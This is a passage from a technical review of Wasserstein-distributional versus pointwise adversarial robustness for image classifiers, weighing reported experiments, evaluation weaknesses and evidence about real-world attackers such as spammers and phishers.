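The gains under attack are between 0.5 and 0.9 points. On a smaller network trained with PGD, the soft limit raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.5% to 44.8%, measured on 1,000 images. A larger radius does not explain the improvement. Bui and colleagues also trained the smaller network with a hard limit of 0.034, close to the distance the soft-limit attack reached. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose only from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 48.9% for the soft limit.

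Bui and colleagues did not test the networks with a shared budget, but their results at larger radii are relevant. At a radius of 20/255, the soft limit raised the smaller network's accuracy under attack from 3.6% to 7.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at 86.4%. If the gains survive stronger attacks and the network is no worse at radii below 8/255, its accuracy under pointwise attacks is at least as high at every radius as without the soft limit, so it is also at least as robust to distributional attacks.

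But these tests at larger radii used only PGD, and some of the results need a stronger check. On MNIST, with both networks trained at a radius of 0.3, TRADES with a soft limit kept 94.5% accuracy at 0.4, compared with 0.6% for ordinary TRADES. Such a large difference could reflect real robustness, or PGD could have missed adversarial examples because the gradients were misleading.

### TRADES with a $W_2$ attack

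In their 2025 paper on training, Bai and colleagues put a genuinely shared budget into TRADES. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big],$$

where the supremum is over couplings that start from $P$ and have a root mean square distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The second $L$ is the cross-entropy between the network's two outputs. They use $\beta=6$ and an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

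The attack is 20-step Wasserstein PGD with the rectified DLR loss, but the parameter update uses cross-entropy. The rectified DLR loss is constant on misclassified inputs, so a network could not learn from its errors by minimising it.

Wasserstein PGD needs the number $\Upsilon$, the root mean square of the gradient sizes over the whole training set. This number changes whenever the parameters change, and recomputing it in full for every batch would take far too long. Bai and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

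1. Draw a random 10% of the training set and compute an estimate $\hat\Upsilon$ from it.
2. Move the running value towards the estimate with $\Upsilon\leftarrow\Upsilon+\eta(\hat\Upsilon-\Upsilon)$, where $\eta$ is 0.1 or 1.
3. Compute $\Upsilon_B$, the same quantity for the current batch $B$, and give the batch a budget of $\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$.
4. Attack the batch with that budget and update the network.

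If $\Upsilon=2$, a batch with $\Upsilon_B=3$ gets a budget of 12/255 and one with $\Upsilon_B=1$ gets 4/255. For a fixed network and an exact $\Upsilon$, the squared budgets of all the batches average $\varepsilon^2$, so the combined attack stays within the Wasserstein ball. The sample contains 4,000 pictures and each batch contains 512, so estimating $\Upsilon$ takes about two fifths as many gradient computations as the 20-step attack. Using only the latest estimate ($\eta=1$) gave the best result for every network, although it made $\Upsilon$ fluctuate more.

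Splitting the budget by batch weakens the attack for some networks. On the original TRADES network, the full $W_2$ attack left 57.6% accuracy, the batch version 64.0% and the pointwise attack 70.6%. The batch version thus achieved only about half of the extra damage. On the two networks pretrained with synthetic data, it was within one point of the full attack. (All these accuracies are well above the test-set figures, probably because they come from training pictures.)

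### Fine-tuning five robust networks

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks that others had trained against pointwise attacks. They considered an objective with both a pointwise and a $W_2$ term but left it for later because of the computation involved. Fine-tuning ran for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images. They used the other 10,000 to choose the best epoch.

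They tried two ways of starting fine-tuning. One replaces the last layer's parameters with random values and trains only that layer, while the other adds a little noise to all the parameters and trains the whole network. The table gives percentage accuracies before and after fine-tuning for the best settings they found.

| Network | Extra data in pretraining | Clean | Pointwise | $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
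| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | none | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and others (2020) | external photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and others (2023) | 20 million synthetic pictures | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang and others (2023) | 20 million synthetic pictures | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

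Accuracy under $W_2$ rose by 1.2 to 9.7 points across the five networks. Pointwise accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks without extra data and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Clean accuracy fell for all five, by 1.21, 1.10, 3.55, 3.28 and 0.99 points in the order of the table.

The results depended heavily on the settings. Retraining only the last layer lowered the TRADES network's $W_2$ accuracy to between 37.9% and 41.8%, but worked best for the two networks trained with synthetic data. Training all of the Cui network at the higher learning rate cut its clean accuracy to 64.4% or less. The table reports whichever of several combinations of settings had the highest $W_2$ accuracy on the test set, which slightly favours the fine-tuned networks.

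Bai and colleagues attribute the pointwise losses to fine-tuning on a small data set after pretraining on a much larger one. That is plausible, but a similar explanation could apply to the gains. The experiment had no control in which the same networks received 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES, with the same noise and the same choice of the best epoch, so it is unclear how much of the TRADES network's improvement came from the $W_2$ attack and how much from further training. A second control could have used pointwise attacks with a larger radius, since a $W_2$ attacker also moves some images further than 8/255.

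### The same attack in training and testing

The $W_2$ test used 20-step Wasserstein PGD with the rectified DLR loss, the same attack as in training apart from the division into batches. A network can score better against this attack even if the nearest misclassified points are no further from the original pictures. Wasserstein PGD moves pictures in proportion to their gradients, so if fine-tuning makes the gradients more equal, the attack spreads its budget over many pictures and may flip few of them. Accuracy under $W_2$ was 14 to 18 points below pointwise accuracy before fine-tuning and 9 to 13 points below it afterwards, which is compatible with this explanation but also with a true increase in distances.

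On every defended CIFAR-10 network tested, accuracy was lower under the search-and-allocate attack WDA than under Wasserstein PGD, and the difference was greater than the largest gain from fine-tuning. Testing with a stronger attack could therefore remove these gains or show them to be larger. Bai and colleagues report no results with WDA or AutoAttack for the fine-tuned networks.

The pointwise test was also fairly weak. It used 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, which left the original TRADES network with 57.05% accuracy. Bui and colleagues list 53.08% for that network under AutoAttack, and this 4-point gap is larger than any change in pointwise accuracy that fine-tuning produced.

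In theory, a network's $W_2$ accuracy can rise only if its pointwise accuracy rises at some radius. Three networks gained under $W_2$ but lost accuracy both on clean images and under pointwise attack at 8/255. If their true $W_2$ accuracy rose, their pointwise accuracy must have risen at another radius, most likely above 8/255. Running AutoAttack at several radii before and after fine-tuning would test the $W_2$ gains without a distributional attack.

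### Attacks that do not waste distance

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) revisit the penalised $W_2$ attacker of Sinha and colleagues in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. A penalty weight high enough to rule out poor local maxima also keeps the perturbations tiny, so they use a lower weight and improve the search for perturbations.

The improvement uses cyclical monotonicity, a property of optimal transport. A set of moves has this property if no exchange of destinations lowers the total squared distance. The best attack must have it, because otherwise an exchange would lower the penalty without changing the attacked distribution. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, gradient ascent takes the point $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and the point $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The squared distances add up to 36.6, and swapping the destinations reduces the total to 28.0.

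The paper has two methods:

- Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) alternates between gradient ascent and reassignment. At each reassignment, every picture in the batch takes whichever of the batch's current destinations gives it the highest penalised loss. Several pictures may take the same one.
- ICNN-DRO trains a second network to produce the attack. This network is convex in its input, and its gradient gives each picture's destination. Gradients of convex functions are always cyclically monotone, so no reassignment is necessary.

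For CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 200 epochs and then trained it against each attack for another 50. The distributional attacks used a penalty of 30 per unit of squared $l_2$ distance. The test attacks were pointwise, with an $l_2$ radius of 0.5. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
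| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 |
| Pointwise PGD, radius 0.5 | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 |
| Penalised, separate ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 |
| MPA | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 |

ICNN-DRO beat pointwise training by 7.5 points under AutoAttack, even though the test used the pointwise threat. It took about six times as long as pointwise training and three times as long as separate ascent. Both new methods also beat pointwise training on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. However, ordinary training was the most accurate on two newer test sets collected to resemble CIFAR-10, scoring 87.1% and 83.1%, compared to 82.6% and 80.1% for ICNN-DRO.

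All the accuracies under attack are low by current standards. The RobustBench $l_2$ networks in the earlier Wasserstein PGD experiments averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at the same radius. Many of those networks are larger or had more training data, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim for a state-of-the-art training procedure. Even so, the new methods may gain less over a stronger pointwise baseline.

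Reassignment is also unlikely to explain MPA's gain on CIFAR-10. If the colour values of two pictures differ by a root mean square of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the pictures are 5.5 apart in the $l_2$ norm. With a penalty weight of 30, moving a picture that far adds a penalty of more than 900. This is far more than any plausible rise in cross-entropy, so MPA would almost never reassign a picture to another's destination. MPA also used 30 ascent steps instead of 20 and a fixed step size instead of an adaptive one, and either could have made its attack stronger.

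Reassignment has more scope when the data have few dimensions. In a pole-balancing experiment, the attacker varied only the pole's mass and length, and controllers could last up to 1,000 steps. With a heavy pole, they averaged 179 steps after ordinary training, 279 after separate ascent, 426 after MPA and 725 after ICNN-DRO.

### Transfer in each direction

Robustness from pointwise training partly carries over to the distributional threat. At a $W_2$ radius of 8/255, WDA reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy almost to zero, while pointwise-trained networks kept some of theirs, though a better attack might lower it further. Networks that are more robust to pointwise attacks also tend to be more robust to distributional ones. Before fine-tuning, the five networks that Bai and colleagues tested ranked in the same order under both attacks.

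In the other direction, distributional training usually protects against pointwise attacks, but not reliably better than pointwise training does. It did worse than iterated FGSM training on MNIST, and fine-tuning lowered pointwise accuracy in three of five cases. Under AutoAttack, the clearest gains over matched pointwise training come from Bui and colleagues, whose attack was nearly pointwise, and from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, whose baseline was weak.

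Distributional training is meant to improve distributional accuracy, but whether it does is even less certain. Of these experiments, only those of Bai and colleagues compare accuracy before and after such training under a fixed shared budget, and they cover five networks and one family of attacks.

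## Which attackers and data shifts each threat model describes

Proofs and benchmarks are based on assumptions about what an attacker can do. Evidence about real attackers is needed to tell whether they have those abilities and would use them. Much of that evidence comes from spam, phishing and malware, where people make money by evading classifiers.

### What each attacker must know and control

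The pointwise attacker works on one input at a time. In the white-box setting, the attacker needs the network's parameters and precise control over every pixel.

The distributional attacker needs to know more than the pointwise attacker. Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. The attacker needs the distribution because the best plan flips inputs up to a distance $t$, which depends on all the inputs. An attacker who knows $t$ can still attack inputs one by one as they arrive.

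An attacker who only wants profit would follow the same rule even without a budget. Suppose each error earns $v$ and moving an input a distance $D$ costs $cD^p$. The move is profitable if $D<(v/c)^{1/p}$, which is again a fixed threshold. This is the penalised attacker of Sinha and colleagues, with a penalty of $c/v$. This model fits an attacker who handles many inputs and can shift effort from one to another. It assumes that a single conspicuous change does not spoil the attack.

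### Spam, malware and a road sign

A spam campaign resembles the distributional model in having many messages and a total cost, but a spammer has no original messages to stay close to. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of spam images that senders compose from scratch to get past a filter, requiring only that the advertisement still reach the reader. A spammer who finds one version that works can send it to everybody. The average distance between that version and the messages it replaces may exceed any small Wasserstein budget, even though the extra copies take no effort to write.

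The costs of a campaign also don't add up in the way a Wasserstein budget assumes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should model attackers by what an attack costs them. A poster for the paper quotes the view that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks, not the optimisation behind each one. Because that cost is fixed, each further input takes little extra effort once the tool exists, and the attacker has hardly any reason to ration effort between inputs. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, likewise notes that automatic optimisers let attackers produce adversarial examples on a large scale.

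The budget doesn't account for the risk of sending many inputs. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. Someone who submits thousands of slightly different posts may therefore fail because of the number of posts, however small the changes are.

Malware authors must keep their program working, but it does not have to resemble any other program. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that an attacker would start from a randomly chosen malicious program and make only small changes, because attackers can already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it.

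The altered stop sign is a common example in papers on pointwise attacks because the attacker has a single target. But the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over requires no machine learning and works in any light (Gilmer et al., 2018). A pointwise limit of 8/255 forbids both. A $W_1$ limit of 0.0001 or more permits them if the sign is one picture among 10,000, because replacing one picture completely shifts the distribution by at most 0.0001. Accuracy then falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, but average accuracy is the wrong measure of harm here because one missed stop sign can cause a crash.

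### The case against small limits

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they may submit. The strictest category allows only changes that a person cannot detect. Others require the attacker to preserve the content of a given input, to deliver content of the attacker's choice, or only to avoid suspicion. The loosest category has no restriction. The researchers found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing, for instance, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes.

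They also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its $l_\infty$ limit of 0.3. An attack that changed only background pixels outside the digit's immediate surroundings reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

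An even simpler attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes it easier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) derives a break-even rule from the same trade-off. The rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the robust network is no worse on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. The robust network is then worth using only if its loss of accuracy is smaller than the ordinary network's accuracy times the share of inputs under attack. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, it may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, which would be justified only if attacks made up at least 8% of inputs, before counting the extra cost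 of training. The break-even point changes when an adversarial error does far more damage than an ordinary one, as it may in fraud.

### What incidents and practitioners report

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also examined data from a company that sells a deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. The data cover only one company and one month, and would not include pages that fooled the detector completely.

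Two teams that relied only on their knowledge of the field also did well in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. One won with 320 queries, and the other came third with 608. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries alone doesn't show how long an attack takes.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then reported by their recipients. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automatic scanners. A cloaked page need not be near a classifier's decision boundary, because the classifier may never receive it.

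Attackers who do target the model often lack the access they need. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that all six attack types they considered, including evasion at test time, were relevant in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access, such as an unrealistic number of queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attacks on network intrusion detection systems are similarly limited, because outsiders cannot see the gradients and the features depend on one another too closely for an attacker to change them freely.

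Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company, but they consider evasion with partial or minimal knowledge realistic. They cite an evaluation in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. They make exceptions for companies that have already lost data to a break-in and for products that run on the user's own machine. Researchers took apart one such product, Cylance's malware detector, and found strings that made malicious files look harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust training as one of the few workable defences there.

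An attacker who doesn't compute gradients can still fit the $l_p$ model, because the limit restricts the size of a change and not the method of finding it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that such an attacker can try random changes and keep the best one, as Square Attack does with images. The streams, signs and spam images are stronger evidence against the $l_p$ model because they break the limit itself. Most of them would also break a small Wasserstein budget if an attacker used them on every input.

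The incident record has not become much more informative since 2022. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the same database between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chains for 7, which leaves 9 for all other categories. But victims may not notice an evasion attack, and those who do have few places to report it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that AI security incident reporting lacked practical standards. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Four vendors' policies listed adversarial examples as eligible, and one excluded them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute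 gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it.

### Why researchers keep a simple limit

According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ian Goodfellow, Goodfellow and others introduced the $l_p$ limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not as a description of real attackers. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The limit makes results easy to check, because anyone can subtract the original picture from the altered one, confirm that no colour value changed by more than, say, 8/255, and run the network. Carlini and colleagues also see a scientific reason for such tests, because they measure a gap between people and machines that ordinary accuracy does not reveal.

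Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend research on well-defined problems, although their main concern is attacks on generative models. They call $l_p$ robustness necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and describe it as still largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on a carefully limited problem are unlikely to make progress on a vaguer one. They also ask researchers to state whether they aim for real security or scientific understanding, since the two call for different standards.

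A network must be robust to small pixel changes to withstand an attacker who can make arbitrary larger ones, but it can withstand an attacker who can only put stickers on a sign without this robustness, since that attacker cannot set each pixel separately.

Gilmer and colleagues had already objected that the best solutions to the toy problem essentially optimise the metric and do not seem to carry over to other threats. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts $l_p$ as a natural starting point but notes that progress on RobustBench has plateaued. It looks for threat models that treat some directions and some inputs differently from others.

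Anyone can also check a distributional attack by averaging the distances between the originals and the altered copies, which the attacker publishes in pairs. The scores are less settled, however. Better attacks lowered the $W_2$ accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by more than 20 points, so a defender who reported the earlier figure as progress would have mistaken a weak attack for a better defence. The pointwise benchmark is currently better for tracking defences over time.

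### Objections to the Wasserstein ball

The distributional model does not limit how much a single image can change, so it can permit changes that alter what the picture shows. It also permits some realistic attacks that the pointwise model forbids. On MNIST with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3, a $W_1$ attacker could repaint the background of 30% of the digits from black to white, and a $W_2$ attacker could repaint 9%. Those pictures keep their true labels, but the same budget would let the attacker replace just as many digits with digits of another class. No radius allows one change without the other, because the distance depends on the size of the change and not on its meaning.

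A cap on each move that excludes the false labels also excludes the repainted backgrounds. A better distance between pictures might separate the two, but choosing one is as hard for the distributional model as for the pointwise one. A Wasserstein ball built on an $l_r$ norm has the norm's faults, such as the large distance it assigns to shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, and the modeller must also choose $p$. In theory, the transport cost can be almost anything, including money or hours of work, and real attackers have a limited total of each. That would be a good reason to prefer a shared budget if someone measured those costs. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

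Evidence that real attackers follow something like the optimal plan would also support the distributional model, but the incident search by Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples at all. A worst-case guarantee holds whether or not anyone carries out the worst attack. This is a sound defence of a certificate, but it does not justify giving up accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist an attacker who may never appear.

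### The ball as uncertainty about future data

The Wasserstein ball can also be interpreted without an attacker. Bai and colleagues connect it with Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities. The training data may represent the true distribution badly, and the ball contains the other distributions that the designer wants to allow for. This interpretation fits the phishing evidence, since Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of that detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observes that a defender often cannot tell whether strange inputs are an attack or just something new, so a guarantee that covers both would be useful.

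The shared budget matters most for rare, large changes. Suppose fog covers 1% of a camera's pictures and changes their colour values by up to 0.8. Moving those pictures uses 0.008 under $W_1$, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The same change uses 0.08 under $W_2$ and 0.8 under $W_\infty$, both over the limit. A dirty lens that darkens every picture by 5/255 fits within all three budgets, so the pointwise model already covers it.

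Other ordinary shifts fall outside the ball. If the share of trucks among the pictures rises from 10% to 11%, the distance is infinite for every $p$, because the usual transport cost of changing a label is infinite. That makes sense against an attacker who edits images, but it excludes one of the most common ways data change. Covering such shifts requires a finite transport cost for changing a label.

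New photographs of the same kinds of object usually differ from every old one by far more than 8/255 at some pixel, so a Wasserstein ball of that radius around a test set would not contain even a second test set from the same source. Sampling guarantees can hold even when the ball doesn't contain the new data, but they only cover data from the same distribution. A real shift requires either an argument that the new distribution is within the radius or experiments showing that training on the ball helps anyway.

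Experiments give mixed evidence on whether robustness to a Wasserstein ball carries over to natural shifts. Bai and colleagues cite Volpi and others (2018), who used Wasserstein training to improve performance on unseen distributions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, distributional training (ICNN-DRO) did well on corrupted images but worse than ordinary training on the two newer test sets. Relative to the original test set, ICNN-DRO lost 8.8 and 11.3 points on the newer sets, while ordinary training lost 6.0 and 10.0. Robustness to the ball did not predict robustness to that natural shift, but the experiments compared training methods and did not measure each network's accuracy under a fixed $W_p$ budget, which a direct test of prediction would require.

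Distributional training had clearer benefits for the controllers that balance a pole. In the later of the two experiments, the attacker could change only the pole's mass and length, so nearly every distribution in the ball described poles that could exist. By contrast, a ball in pixel space consists mostly of images that no camera would produce, and a network can use much of its capacity to resist them.

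### A ball of tasks

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to distributions over whole tasks. It studies in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In its theory, a task is a list of $d$ weights $\beta$. The prompt contains $N$ inputs with outputs computed from $\beta$ plus noise, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The adversary may replace the distribution of $\beta$ with any distribution within $W_2$ distance $\rho$ of it.

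Moving a task changes the examples and the correct answer together, so the false labels that trouble the image version do not arise. For a simplified one-layer model with attention heads of dimension $m$, the worst expected loss is at most the ordinary loss plus

$$C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{d/m}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N},$$

and a remainder of order $1/N$. A larger $m$ shrinks the first term, and from this Zhang and colleagues conclude that the radius a model can tolerate grows like $\sqrt m$. The second term does not contain $m$, so at a fixed number of examples it eventually limits what the bound can guarantee, however large the model.

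On synthetic tasks with $m$ from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable radius grew roughly like $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and found that a model had to be capable of in-context learning before it could be robust. They describe the evidence from these models as qualitative.
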